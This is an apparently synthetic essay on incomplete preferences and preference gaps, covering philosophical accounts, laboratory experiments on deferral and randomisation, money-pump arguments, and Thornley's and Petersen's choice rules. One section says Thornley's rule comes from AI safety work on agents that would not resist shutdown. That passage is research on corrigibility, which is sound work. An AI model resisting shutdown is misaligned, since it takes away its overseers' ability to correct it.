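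Even Ben will probably want to stay in music after a few years. Nien-hê Hsieh offered an explanation in 2007, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A career succeeds only if the person keeps at it, so someone who constantly switches between law and music never really has a career in either. A successful career may also require the person to come to value what is good about it, and other careers may then not appeal to them in the same way.

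If Hsieh is right, Ben may acquire a preference without making the kind of commitment Chang describes, but it is a preference between different options from the ones he started with. At the start he was comparing a first year in music with a first year in law. Now he is comparing a fourth year in music with a first year in law. To find out whether the original gap has closed, we would have to ask which career he would prefer if he were starting again. If he has become so attached to music that he would prefer it even then, the gap has closed. If he would still have no preference, and £1,000 would not give him one, the gap remains.

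Broome accepts that a decision can create value in the way Hsieh describes, but doubts that it always does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Broome thinks that someone who chooses law over music has also chosen law over any worse career in music. If a worse career in music comes up later, they should stick to that decision, though they may change their mind if they repudiate the earlier choice. Changing their mind may leave them worse off than they could have been, but Broome finds this neither irrational nor puzzling. Broome does find it puzzling if a person endorses both decisions at the same time.

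Broome thinks that these cases involve vagueness rather than incommensurability, but the account of decisions applies to Ben either way. Once Ben has turned down law at £60,000, he can turn it down at £59,000 because he has already decided, even if he doesn't prefer music to law. Chang (2005) proposes a similar restriction. Someone who gives up one option for another on a par with it may not then exchange the second for a worse version of the first, although they could have chosen that worse version had they not made the earlier choice. In *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, Handfield (2013) suggests that people who regard options as incommensurate will reasonably follow a rule of thumb that favours the status quo. That would also keep Ben in music without giving him a preference for it.

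Staying in a career is weak evidence that a person's gap in preference has closed. A lifelong musician may have come to prefer music to law, but they may also be protecting years of work or keeping to a decision.

### Preferences that people construct when asked

Another reason to doubt that particular gaps last is the view that many preferences do not exist until someone asks for them. Kim's *The Locality and Globality of Instrumental Rationality* draws on research that the psychologists Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein began in the late 1960s, which found that people's stated preferences often depend on how an experimenter elicits them.

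In one study, students chose between a job paying $31,500 with 15 days' holiday and one paying $36,500 with 5 days. Later they named the salary at which a job with 5 days' holiday would be as attractive as the first job. Most students chose the better-paid job but named a salary above $36,500, which implies that they preferred the job with more holiday. Kim distinguishes the judgments people make for a particular decision from their background attitudes, which are fairly stable across decisions. The students made judgments in both tasks, but those judgments did not express a single stable ranking.

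When someone has not yet constructed a preference, whether they have a preference gap depends on how they would construct it. If a student would give the same answer however the question was put, we might as well say that they had the preference all along, since a disposition can exist before anything triggers it. But if their answer would depend on how the question was put, they had no preference beforehand. Suppose that this second student has not yet compared two jobs but prefers more money to less. They prefer either job with a raise to the same job without one, but have no preference between the two jobs, even if only one comes with a raise. This is a preference gap by definition, but it is not stable, because the student would form a preference when asked, and a different question might have led them to form the opposite one.

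A defender of completeness therefore cannot treat the students' answers as reports of a complete ranking they already had, and someone who believes in lasting gaps cannot assume that a gap lasted long once someone asked about it.

Even if people always formed a preference as soon as they seriously faced a choice, gaps could remain, because people face very few of the possible choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone choosing one of five objects does not have to rank the other four if she knows which she likes best. Kim argues that nobody could form a coherent set of preferences for every possible decision, because that would mean considering every possible consequence, including owning a donkey that wears a blue hat. It would also mean evaluating complete descriptions of how the world might be, which are too complex for anyone to grasp.

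Some of this incompleteness is trivial. Ben may never have compared a free holiday with a broken leg, but his existing attitudes already settle which he would prefer. For other pairs, like law and music, his attitudes do not settle it, and neither would a small improvement to one option. Faced with such a pair, he may commit himself to one option, or construct a preference in response to how someone words the question. By then he will be comparing other jobs, homes and plans, and his attitudes will not settle some of those comparisons either.

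Even if each gap closes when he faces it, he therefore has a lasting tendency to have gaps between options he has not yet considered. This supports a weaker version of premise 2, that people always have some gaps, though not always the same ones. The weaker version is a problem for a definition that requires an agent to have a complete ranking of all possible options at any one time. But the objector still needs people like Ben, whose gaps remain open when they choose, to challenge a definition that requires only a ranking of the options the agent faces.

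## Measuring preference gaps in experiments

Ben took the music job only because its letter was on top of the pile, but an experimenter who saw that choice would record a preference for music. *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness* (2005) explains that someone with complete preferences could have taken whatever an undecided person takes.

The experimenter would learn only a little more by asking Ben several times, since people without preference gaps also switch between options, often even in simple tasks. Adeney (2026) reports in *Motivating Mixtures* that in an experiment by Agranov and Ortoleva, 71% of participants gave different answers to the same question about two lotteries when asked it several times in a row, and 90% did when other questions came in between.

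Experimenters have therefore tried letting people do something other than choose a single option.

| What subjects may do | Sign of a gap | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Say "I do not know" | They say it | Inattention, or liking what the experimenter does with the answer |
| Put off the choice for a small fee | They pay the fee | Hoping to learn more, or wanting to keep their options open |
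| Choose several options at once | Their choices across many menus fit incomplete preferences better than complete ones | Mistakes, or taking whatever is good enough |
| Leave the choice to chance | They do so | Indifference, hedging or a taste for gambling |

### Letting people say "I do not know"

In the 1980s, Cohen and colleagues let subjects say that they did not know which of two options they preferred, and about 10% showed indecision. But the experimenter then chose for them, which may have discouraged some people from giving that answer and encouraged others. Cubitt and colleagues (2015) asked subjects to compare a gamble with a list of rising sums of money, and 87% said at least once that they were unsure. They also had to name the single sum at which they would switch. Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) point out in *Choice, deferral, and consistency* that only this switching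 point affected subjects' pay, so subjects had no financial reason to report the range of their uncertainty accurately.

Nielsen and Rigotti tried to supply such a reason. They recruited over 1,300 people online, 639 of them in the main sample, and offered them gambles on whether a dictionary's "word of the day" would be a verb three days later. One gamble paid $9 if the word was not a verb and $11 if it was. Another paid $14 if it was not and $2 if it was. Subjects compared each of these two with 25 gambles. In each comparison, they could rank either gamble higher, rank both exactly the same, or say they did not know how they ranked them.

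An algorithm used the answers to estimate each subject's preferences, then picked a gamble for them in a question they had never faced. It ignored every comparison where the subject had answered "I don't know". Subjects therefore had a reason to report any preference they had, and to answer "I don't know" when they had none, because a guess could distort the estimate. The scheme cannot guarantee honesty, because subjects might form odd beliefs about the algorithm. But of those who never answered "I don't know", fewer than 1% said they had distrusted the algorithm.

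In the main sample, 39% of subjects said "I don't know" at least once, but this answer accounted for only about 3% of all comparisons. Those subjects gave it an average of 3.3 times in 50 comparisons, and the most undecided subject gave it 17 times.

Subjects seem to have understood the difference between a gap and a tie. When they compared a gamble with itself, 93% ranked the two the same and fewer than 1% said they did not know. They also tended to report ties between gambles with similar payoffs and gaps between gambles with very different ones, much as Raz and Chang would expect. They took slightly longer to report a gap than a preference (10.5 seconds compared with 8.8), but the difference could be due to chance.

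In a further treatment with 200 new subjects, the share who said "I don't know" at least once rose to 76%. Nielsen and Rigotti take this as a sign that gaps are more common when options are complex. But they made the options more complex by hiding some of the payoffs or requiring arithmetic to work them out. For example, 36% of subjects could not rank a gamble that paid $14 or an unknown sum against one that paid $14 or a different unknown sum. Those subjects lacked information, and most would presumably have formed a preference if told the sums. The result helps to validate the method, because it shows that people will say "I don't know" when they lack information, but it is poor evidence that three-quarters of people have lasting gaps.

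Nielsen and Rigotti also ran a check that resembles the small-improvement test. When a subject could not rank a gamble against one of the two fixed gambles, the researchers looked at how the subject compared better-paying gambles with that same fixed gamble. When subjects had a strict preference, they favoured the better-paying gamble 87% of the time, as theories of incomplete preference predict. However, the figure was almost the same, at 89%, for subjects who had reported a tie. The check also counts only strict preferences, whereas the small-improvement test depends on how often people still have no preference after the improvement.

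### Tastes, beliefs and noise

A person might be unable to rank two gambles because they are unsure how likely the outcomes are, or because they are unsure how much risk they are willing to take. Suppose the chance of a verb is π. The two gambles above then pay, on average,

9(1 − π) + 11π = 9 + 2π and 14(1 − π) + 2π = 14 − 12π.

The two gambles have equal average payoffs when π is 5/14, or about 36%. Someone who cares only about the average, but can only say that π is between 30% and 40%, cannot rank them. At 30% the riskier gamble averages $10.40 and the safer one $9.60, but at 40% the averages are $9.20 and $9.80. This gap in the person's preferences comes from their beliefs. Someone who is certain that π is one third knows that the riskier gamble pays about 33 cents more on average, but may still not know whether that makes up for the risk of getting only $2. In that case, the gap comes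 from their tastes.

Better information about the odds would close a preference gap that comes from beliefs, but it need not close one that comes from tastes. Nielsen and Rigotti trace most of the gaps they found to tastes. Of the subjects who were unsure how likely a verb was, 43% reported a gap at least once, compared with 36% of those who were sure. Subjects who gave a wider range of probabilities were no more likely to report gaps. When Nielsen and Rigotti told about 300 new subjects the exact probability, 37% still reported a gap, compared with 39% before.

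This is good evidence that uncertainty about the odds was not the main cause. It is weaker evidence that the cause was taste, since some subjects may have found the gambles hard to work out. The taste here is also an attitude to risk, which is quite different from an unresolved conflict between money and creative work.

Every subject also faced the same comparisons in a forced-choice version, with only the two rankings available. Subjects reversed 14% of the strict preferences they had reported when they could say "I don't know", and 95% of subjects reversed at least one. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that reversals reveal gaps that people are unaware of. If we count reversals as gaps, 98% of subjects have incomplete preferences.

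That figure sounds dramatic, but random slips could easily produce it. Each subject reported about 45 strict preferences. If a subject had only a 7% chance of slipping on each, half the observed rate, the chance of at least one reversal would be

1 − 0.93⁴⁵ ≈ 0.96.

Mistakes were common. When one gamble paid more than the other whatever the word turned out to be, subjects reported preferring it only 89% of the time.

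Nielsen and Rigotti have better evidence than the total. The comparisons on which many subjects reversed were also the ones on which many others said "I don't know", with correlations of 0.83 and 0.80 for the two fixed gambles. But we would also expect more slips when two gambles are close in value, and people may find those comparisons hard even if they have no preference gaps. Forced choices also violated transitivity more often, in 4.0% of cases compared with 1.7% for strict preferences in the free version. Nielsen and Rigotti accept that random variation in choice could account for some of the reversals.

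Noise may explain much of a related kind of reversal, in which people choose one option but put a higher value on the other, as the students did with jobs and holidays. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) reports that between 80% and 90% of experiments on such reversals fit stable preferences with noise added. The fit is often worse once the analysis accounts for each subject's own stated valuation, so noise may not explain everything. Still, a reversal by itself is weak evidence of a gap, and the 39% who said they did not know are a better guide than the 98%.

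### Letting people defer or choose several options

The economist Thomas Schelling once went to buy an encyclopedia, found two attractive ones, and left with neither, although he would have bought either if it had been the only one in the shop. Costa-Gomes and colleagues retell this story and built an experiment on the same idea. They used five headsets with similar prices but different features, and showed subjects all 26 possible menus of two or more. One group had to choose a headset from every menu, while the other could click "I'm not choosing now" instead.

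At the end, the computer drew one menu for each subject, who then had to choose a headset from it. One subject in four won the headset they chose. In the first version, winners started with £7 and lost £1 if they had deferred at that menu, or £4 if they had chosen and then changed their mind. Those who deferred could expect to try the headsets on before choosing, so some may have been paying for information. A second version removed this opportunity and cut the cost of deferring to 50p.

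According to Nielsen and Rigotti, 35% of the subjects who could defer did so. Costa-Gomes and colleagues found that people who could defer generally chose more consistently than people who had to choose. Most of those who deferred departed from utility maximisation mainly by hesitating rather than by contradicting themselves. They also scored higher on a questionnaire about indecisiveness than people who never deferred, which makes it less likely that they were clicking at random. But the difference in consistency between people who could defer and people who had to choose shrank during the experiment, apparently because those who had to choose worked out what they wanted. Some of the preference gaps may therefore have lasted less than an hour.

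Deferral doesn't clearly separate a gap from indifference, because a person who ranks two headsets equally might also put off choosing. Gerasimou (2021), in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, addressed this by letting subjects choose as many options from a menu as they liked. The options were six pairs of £10 gift cards for places such as supermarkets, coffee shops and a bookshop. The analysis covered 273 subjects, who each saw 50 menus of two to four pairs. Subjects who chose everything on a menu received one of the pairs at random. About half could also defer, which cost them 30p if the computer drew that menu at the end.

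If a subject ranks two pairs of cards, A and B, as equally good, the subject should choose both or neither whenever both are on the menu. A subject with a preference gap between A and B should defer when only those two are available, but choose a third pair, C, if it is available and better than both. These predictions come from a model Gerasimou calls dominant choice, in which people choose an option only if it is at least as good as everything else on the menu. In a rival model, undominated choice, people accept any option if nothing else on the menu is better, which is the standard Sen calls maximising. The rival model separates gaps from indifference less reliably, because we can always reinterpret its ties as gaps without changing the choices it predicts.

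In the latest summary of the study, Gerasimou (2026) reports that about 55% of subjects fit one of the models well. Utility maximisation fits 33% best and incomplete preferences 22%. Among the 135 people who could defer, incomplete preferences were more common than utility maximisation, by 44 people to 30. A subject counted as a good fit if their choices were within about five decisions of matching a model perfectly. Gerasimou also simulated 10,000 randomly choosing subjects for each group, and none came close to that. Of the 37 people who best fitted the dominant-choice model, 30 showed indifference between some pairs of cards and gaps between others. This is perhaps the clearest laboratory evidence that gaps and ties are different states and that one person can have both.

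The evidence that these gaps last is weaker. Gerasimou fitted the models separately to the first and second halves of each person's decisions. Of the 74 people who could defer and whose choices the models explained well, 17 seemed to have incomplete preferences in the first half and to maximise utility in the second. Only 8 moved the other way. Participants received no new information between the halves, so some of them probably settled their preferences by answering the questions.

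Repeating the same menus would show this more directly. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025), in *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, showed people 15 menus of lotteries repeatedly without feedback. They ask whether people's choices come to fit strict preferences over time or fit a stable ranking with ties all along. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) describes a similar design with 75 decisions and a costly option to defer. It contrasts this design with an earlier experiment by Danan and Ziegelmeyer, which left a week between deferring and choosing. The week gives people time to reflect, though a decision about a lottery needs little reflection.

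### Letting people leave the choice to chance

People might be happy to toss a coin between two options because they cannot rank them, because they are indifferent, or because they want to hedge when they do not know the odds. Cettolin and Riedl (2019) offered subjects bets on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn whose contents they did not know. Subjects could take the bet, take a lottery with a known chance of winning, or let a random device decide between the two.

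Cettolin and Riedl tried to separate preference gaps from hedging by measuring how much people would pay to randomise. They assumed that someone with complete preferences who randomises because they like the mixture would pay at least a little for it, so a person who randomises but will pay nothing probably has a gap. According to Adeney, about 16% of participants behaved in ways that fitted both incomplete preferences and a preference for randomising.

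In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) designed a test that does not rely on willingness to pay. They showed 218 subjects pairs of shapes and let them bet on which was larger. For each bet, subjects gave a range of percentages, and if a lottery's chance of winning fell within that range, a coin toss would decide whether they got the bet or the lottery. Subjects also chose one of the two bets or a mix of them in any proportion.

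Suppose someone gives a range of 45% to 55% for both bets and then mixes the bets equally. Halevy and colleagues show that even very general models of complete preferences cannot explain these answers. Here is a simplified version of their argument.

1. The person would rather toss a coin between the left-hand bet and a lottery with a 54% chance of winning than take the lottery. The same is true of the right-hand bet.
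2. If their preferences are complete, each coin toss is at least as good for them as the lottery.
3. If they also like to hedge, an equal mixture of the two coin tosses is at least as good as the lottery too.
4. Exactly one of the bets will win, so the mixture gives a 50% chance half the time and a 54% chance the other half, or 52% overall.
5. But a 52% chance of a prize is worse than a 54% chance.

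If the person has a preference gap, the argument fails at line 2, because they toss the coin only when they cannot rank the bet and the lottery.

Subjects mixed the two bets in 63% of rounds. Indifference could explain 32% of these cases and hedging another 38%. Halevy and colleagues attribute the remaining 30% to incomplete preferences. They also compared a pair of squares with a pair of rectangles that had almost the same areas. Subjects were about equally good at spotting the larger shape in each pair, but the share of answers that complete preferences could not explain rose from 19% for the squares to 28% for the rectangles. Comparing rectangles means weighing height against width, so gaps may depend on the number of dimensions as well as on difficulty. But one shape in each pair was in fact larger, so subjects could have closed every gap by measuring the shapes.

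Noise played a much larger role in Adeney's own experiment, which had 900 participants. Participants first mixed two lotteries in any proportion. Later they could choose one of the original lotteries, their own mixture, or any combination of the two. Someone who had chosen 70% of one lottery and 30% of the other because they liked that mixture best should now take only the mixture, while someone whose 70% reflected a noisy preference for the first lottery should lean towards that lottery again. Between 75% and 80% of the mixtures fitted noisy preferences, and under 15% fitted a taste for mixing.

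Adeney tried to detect gaps by letting participants skip a question and accept an unknown lottery instead. They skipped 10% to 15% of the questions in the first part. This method probably misses some gaps, since a person who cannot rank two lotteries may still prefer either of them to an unknown one. Halevy and colleagues may overcount gaps, because they include whatever their models of complete preference fail to explain.

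### Whether people have a common currency of value

Most of these experiments use gambles or goods with a known price. Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, set gambles aside because they may not represent everyday decisions, and consider choices such as that between a better-paid job and one with shorter hours. They argue that people have no common currency of value, such as utility or happiness, for everything that matters to them. People instead compare options by whichever "covering value" suits their goals, their current state or the context.

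In Walasek and Brown's main example, a university has to choose between two candidates for a lectureship. One has an h-index (a measure of how often other researchers cite someone's work) of 62 and a teaching score of 4 out of 10. The other has an h-index of 40 and a teaching score of 7. The selectors can easily say who is the better researcher and who is the better teacher. But according to Walasek and Brown, the selectors have no further scale of academic quality for judging whether 22 points on the h-index outweigh 3 points for teaching. If the selectors look at this pair in isolation, they have to decide by one value or the other.

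They could also count how many values favour each candidate, which requires only rankings. But this can produce inconsistent preferences. Suppose there are three candidates and three values:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Ann | Bob | Cat |
| Teaching | Bob | Cat | Ann |
| Administration | Cat | Ann | Bob |

Ann beats Bob on two of the three values, Bob beats Cat on two, and Cat beats Ann on two, so the selectors prefer Ann to Bob, Bob to Cat, and Cat to Ann. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no way of combining rankings of three or more options meets a short list of reasonable conditions. Walasek and Brown conclude that people without a common currency for comparing values inevitably make some inconsistent choices, such as the reversals that experimenters observe.

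Walasek and Brown admit it is hard to prove that no common currency exists, but they argue that many puzzling patterns of choice are less surprising if there is none. However, a person who applied a common currency noisily would also choose inconsistently, so preference reversals do little to show which view is right.

The main evidence for a common currency comes from neuroscience. Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad (2006) recorded neurons in monkeys as they chose between juices. Some neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, behind the eyes, tracked the value of the chosen juice, whichever juice it was. The monkeys also traded one juice for the other at a fairly steady rate. In people, Chib and colleagues (2009) found a nearby region whose activity tracked how much subjects valued snacks, trinkets and money.

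These results make it plausible that brains can put quite different goods on one scale, and they count against the strongest version of Walasek and Brown's claim. They do not show that the scale covers everything a person cares about, or that it always gives a precise answer. Two juices are very similar goods. Walasek and Brown could say that snacks and trinkets share a covering value, such as how much someone wants a small treat, and that this value would not help someone compare teaching with research. Scanning people's brains while they face a hard choice in a small-improvement test would bear on completeness.

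### What a decisive experiment would need

No experiment described here gives people a choice like Ben's, noticeably improves one option, and then retests the same people after they have had time to reflect.

Experiments on preference gaps should use options that involve different kinds of good. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) discusses an interview by Keswani and colleagues about who should receive a kidney. One patient would live 10 more years and has a dependant, while the other would live 20 and has none. The participant said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." This choice is much closer to the cases philosophers discuss than a gamble on a verb is. But people can dread a decision and still have a firm preference, so interviews about hard choices also need a way to test for preference gaps.

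Careers would be a good subject, although an experimenter can't hand them out as prizes. Nielsen and Rigotti describe a method that could help, in which Kessler and colleagues (2019) asked employers to rate imaginary CVs and used the ratings to match the employers with real graduates. An experimenter could instead ask graduates to compare imaginary jobs and use their answers to introduce them to real employers. As in Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment, the matching would ignore any comparison that a graduate could not make.

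Each graduate would first compare two jobs, and could prefer either, rank them exactly level or say that they did not know. The experimenter would then raise the salary of one job, after checking that the graduate would prefer the higher salary within that job. Raises and cuts of several sizes, applied to each job in turn, would distinguish a gap from a failure to notice small differences. The graduates would then spend some time in both kinds of work and answer again a few weeks later, with the questions in a different order. The main explanations predict different answers:

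| | After a noticeable raise | After time in both jobs | Weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | Prefers the improved job | Still ranks the original jobs level, unless the facts surprise them | The same |
| Lack of ordinary information | May have no preference | Prefers one job | Prefers the same job |
| A preference not yet formed | No preference | May have no preference | Prefers one job, perhaps depending on the order of the questions |
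| A lasting gap | No preference | No preference | No preference |

Noise in a single answer could produce any of these rows, so the experimenter would have to repeat some questions and estimate how often each graduate answers by mistake. The experimenter should also check that the graduates' preferences are transitive, because the small-improvement test depends on it. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports incompleteness and intransitivity together in choices under uncertainty, so experimenters cannot assume that people with preference gaps have transitive preferences.

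This experiment would measure what is needed for premise 2, which is how many people still have no preference between the same two jobs after a raise they care about, a trial of both jobs and several weeks of thought. But it still could not rule out ignorance that no experience would remove, or show whether a gap in preference reflects a gap in value.

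## Whether people with gaps can pursue goals well

If experiments found lasting gaps in many people's preferences, a defender of completeness could accept the result but argue that the gaps make people bad at getting what they want, and so poor examples of goal-directed agents.

### Trading down from law to law

The usual support for this reply is the money-pump argument. Gustafsson explains in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) that such an argument is meant to show that an otherwise rational person who violates a supposed requirement of rationality could end up paying for something they could have kept for free, despite knowing in advance what choices they faced. In the standard example, someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. They would pay a little for each swap to an option they prefer, and end up with the option they started with and less money.

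The graduate choosing between law and music seems open to something similar. Music scores 50 on one of their two utility functions and 70 on the other, while law scores 61 on both at £61,000 and 60 on both at £60,000. Suppose the graduate has the law job at £61,000, and someone offers to swap it for the music job. They prefer neither, so they may accept. If someone then offers to swap music for law at £60,000, they again prefer neither and may accept. They would then have the law job at £1,000 a year less, which is worse on both functions, and they could have avoided this by keeping the original job.

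The person with cyclic preferences wants every trade in the series, but the graduate wants neither of these swaps. The graduate's preferences allow them to accept or refuse each one. If they tossed a coin each time, they would end up with law at £60,000 one time in four.

The losses can grow if the offers continue. A graduate who ignores their past choices might swap law at £60,000 for music, then music for law at £59,000, and so on. The swaps stop at about £50,000, because below that salary the graduate prefers music. The most they can lose this way is the width of the gap, £20,000 a year.

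*Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* (Bales, Cohen and Handfield, 2013) describes a version in which the losses can keep growing. The graduate swaps music for law at £60,000, pays £100 to upgrade to law at £61,000, which they prefer, then swaps back to music and begins again, losing £100 each round. Bales and colleagues suggest that planning ahead or taking account of past decisions might solve the problem, but they leave the question open.

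### Remembering what one has turned down

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed a simple rule for agents with gaps: never choose an option that you like less than one you have already turned down. Chang's restriction on exchanges and Broome's view about sticking to decisions are close to this. Here is how the rule affects the graduate who has given up law at £61,000 for music:

| New offer | Going by preferences alone | With Thornley's rule |
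|---|---|---|
| Law at £60,000 | May accept or refuse | Must refuse |
| Law at £61,000 | May accept or refuse | May accept or refuse |
| Law at £71,000 | Must accept | Must accept |

The graduate can still go back to law, but not at a lower salary than the one they gave up, so the pump fails at the second swap. The rule also stops the version with fees. After paying £100 for the upgrade, the graduate cannot return to music, because a music career with £100 less is worse than the one they turned down at the start. They stay in law at £61,000, having paid £100 for an extra £1,000 a year.

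Refusing law at £60,000 does not go against the graduate's preferences, since they do not prefer it to music. Thornley argues that following the rule never goes against an agent's preferences if their strict preferences are transitive, they know which trades are coming, and they can predict their own later choices. Suppose the agent turned down A, and the rule now excludes B because B is worse than A. Following the rule would go against their preferences only if the remaining option, C, were worse than B. But then, by transitivity, C would also be worse than A, so both options would be worse than A. An agent who foresaw this would not have turned A down.

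Without foresight, the rule can forbid every available option. Suppose the graduate leaves law at £61,000 for a music job that falls through, and can then choose only between law at £60,000 and law at £59,000. Read literally, the rule forbids both. The sensible response is to take the higher salary. The gap did not cause the loss, because someone who gives creative value a precise weight of 25 points would also have left law for the music job and had the same bad luck.

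The rule makes choices depend on history. Two graduates with the same preferences and the same offers may have to choose differently because only one of them has turned down law at £61,000. Anyone who thinks a rational choice should depend only on the future will dislike this. But the objection was that gaps make people bad at getting what they want, and a graduate who follows the rule never ends up with an offer they like less than one they turned down. The policy is not strange either, since many people would refuse to go back to an old job for less money.

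### Petersen's result

Thornley's rule comes from work on AI safety. Thornley hopes that AI systems with suitable gaps in their preferences would not resist being shut down, which raises the question of whether they could still be competent. Petersen (2023) answers this question in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* with theorems that apply to any agent with gaps, including a person.

The theorems concern plans, which specify what to do at every later choice. Under Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent first sets aside any plan that is unacceptable given the options still open. It may then choose any remaining plan that was not worse than another plan at an earlier stage. The graduate starts with three plans: stay in law at £61,000, move to music and stay there, or move to music and then to law at £60,000. Once the graduate is in music, taking law at £60,000 looks acceptable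 if they consider only the remaining options, but the second step excludes it because the third plan was worse than the first at the start.

The first part adapts a rule from Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). It removes every option that is worse than another, and then every option that the agent ranks equal to one already removed. If preferences are transitive, the second step removes nothing more, and the rule reduces to Sen's standard of choosing an option that is not worse than any other. Petersen's theorems do not assume transitivity, and require only that the agent's preferences contain no cycle in which each option is at least as preferable as the next and at least one is strictly preferred to the next.

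What the agent can avoid depends on how it plans:

| How the agent chooses | What Petersen shows |
|---|---|
| Looks only at the present choice | Its preferences never force it into a sure loss, if it knows what each option will yield |
| Picks a plan, and reconsiders at each step | It never follows a plan that is worse than another it could have followed |
| Works backwards from the last choice | The same |
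| Picks a plan and sticks to it | The same |

The short-sighted agent has the weakest protection against loss. Nothing forces it into a loss, but it can still end up with one, like the graduate who tosses coins. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent that reconsiders at each step needs the further assumption that the chance of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do after it. The agent that works backwards does not need this assumption, but it must take earlier options into account. Petersen shows that working backwards with Bradley's rule alone does not always prevent a loss.

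So memory matters as well as foresight. A graduate who forgot about law at £61,000 would again be free to accept £60,000. Nobody remembers every option they have declined. But this pump requires someone to offer a slightly worse version of something the person recently gave up, and people tend to notice that when the option is a job.

Petersen also considers agents who do not know that further choices are coming. They may miss something better, but so may agents with complete preferences. However, looking back can gradually remove choices that the agent's preferences leave open, which Petersen calls trammelling. Suppose the graduate, now in music, unexpectedly receives an offer of law at £65,000 and turns it down. The rule then forbids them to accept any lower offer for law. They could originally choose either career when law paid between £50,000 and £70,000, but now they can do so only when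 it pays between £65,000 and £70,000.

Petersen proves that this effect has a limit. If the options fall into classes such that the agent can compare any two options in the same class but none in different classes, then the agent will always remain free to choose at least one option from each class, however many choices arise. The graduate's options do not fall into such classes, because the graduate can compare law at £60,000 with law at £75,000, and law at £75,000 with music, but not law at £60,000 with music. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that the graduate's gap will last, and enough refusals could leave them acting like someone who will not leave music for less than about £70,000.

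John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, raises a related objection in a discussion of the paper. Once the agent has picked a plan, it behaves as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan, so the rule seems to fill all the gaps at the start. Petersen replies that an agent with gaps might choose differently if it faced the same options again, so its choice does not reveal a preference. The paper makes a similar point with the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once we see which way the mule is walking, we can predict where it will end up, but this does not show that it preferred that option when it set off.

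Wentworth is right that the agent's later behaviour may fit a complete ranking. But which ranking it fits depends on the order of the offers and on choices that could have gone the other way. A graduate who started in law and kept turning down better-paid jobs in music would seem to have the opposite taste, even though both graduates started with the same preferences. For someone interested in how well people pursue goals, it is enough that both avoid losses without starting from a complete ranking.

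### Trades that people with gaps may miss

An agent can avoid losses and still miss available gains. Wentworth and David Lorell argue that agents with gaps miss trades that would benefit them, and could do better by agreeing in advance how to fill the gaps. They picture such an agent as a group whose members each have a utility function and can veto any change. In the graduate's case, the group would have two members.

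Suppose the graduate has a law job at £52,000. They can swap it for a music job at £40,000, and then swap that for a law job at £68,000. One member vetoes the first swap because that member's score would fall from 52 to 50. The graduate therefore stays at £52,000, although the two swaps would have brought them £68,000.

Thornley replies that this problem affects only short-sighted agents who keep what they have unless they prefer the immediate alternative. A graduate who sees both offers coming can compare whole plans. Law at £68,000 is better than law at £52,000 on both functions, so the graduate makes both swaps without ever having to decide whether they prefer music to law.

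Chance makes the case harder. Suppose a coin toss will determine the graduate's job. If it lands heads, they will have law at £52,000 and may swap it for music at £40,000. If it lands tails, they will have music at £40,000 and may swap it for law at £68,000. They have four plans:

| Plan | Heads | Tails | Average, creative value worth 10 | Average, creative value worth 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never swap | Law at £52,000 | Music | 51 | 61 |
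| Always swap | Music | Law at £68,000 | 59 | 69 |
| Always choose law | Law at £52,000 | Law at £68,000 | 60 | 60 |
| Always choose music | Music | Music | 50 | 70 |

Always swapping scores 8 points higher than never swapping on both functions. But after the coin lands, the graduate will not prefer to swap, whichever swap they are offered. If they keep what they have whenever they lack a preference, they will never swap, which is the only plan in the table that another plan beats on both functions.

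To gain from swapping, the graduate has to choose the plan before the toss and follow it afterwards. Both outcomes also have to be reasonably likely. With these figures, always swapping scores higher than never swapping on both functions only if the chance of heads is between 10% and 90%. If the graduate knew the coin would land heads, swapping would just mean moving from law to music, and they have no preference between the two.

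Someone with a single weight for creative value could choose any of the three better plans, depending on that weight. They would always choose law if it were below 12, always swap if it were between 12 and 28, and always choose music if it were above 28. If the graduate can also toss a coin between plans, then for any plan that no other plan beats on both functions, there is a single weight between 10 and 30 with which someone could choose it. The more trades the graduate foresees, the more narrowly their plan may determine that weight. This is the strongest part of Wentworth and Lorell's case, because a person who planned an entire life efficiently would act much like someone with a complete ranking.

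Selection could have the same effect without any planning. If people often received such offers, those who swapped would end up with more than those who refused, so learning or competition would favour behaviour that fits a single ranking. But if either part of a person can veto any change, the two parts face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does best by vetoing the swaps it dislikes, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both do so. To escape, they need a way to commit themselves, or repeated dealings in which giving way now brings gains later.

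People also have reasons to leave gaps in their preferences. Each new preference could complete a cycle that exposes the person to a money pump, and keeping preferences consistent takes effort. Bales and colleagues argue that a finite mind could not keep preferences over infinitely many outcomes consistent, so rationality cannot require it. People may also have good reason to refuse to swap one option for another plus a small payment, even if they once had no preference between the two. Someone who, before having children, had no preference between two possible families would not later exchange their actual children for different ones plus a small payment, and they miss no gain by refusing, because they now love the children they have.

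We therefore expect selection to fill gaps mainly where people face many similar trades and can see the results, as they do when buying groceries. In Gerasimou's gift card experiment, more people moved from incomplete preferences to utility maximisation than the other way. This fits the expectation, although the experiment offered no trades of this kind. Most people choose a career only a few times, so selection has much less chance to fill the gap between law and music.

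### Hare's two boxes

Whether the graduate makes a mistake by never swapping depends on a puzzle about risk from Caspar Hare's *Take the Sugar* (2010). Suppose you have no preference between two items, and a dollar added to either makes no difference. Someone tosses a coin to decide which item goes in which of two closed boxes, then puts a dollar in the right-hand box. You may take one box. With the two job offers as the items and an extra £1,000 of salary as the dollar, the boxes contain:

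| | Heads | Tails |
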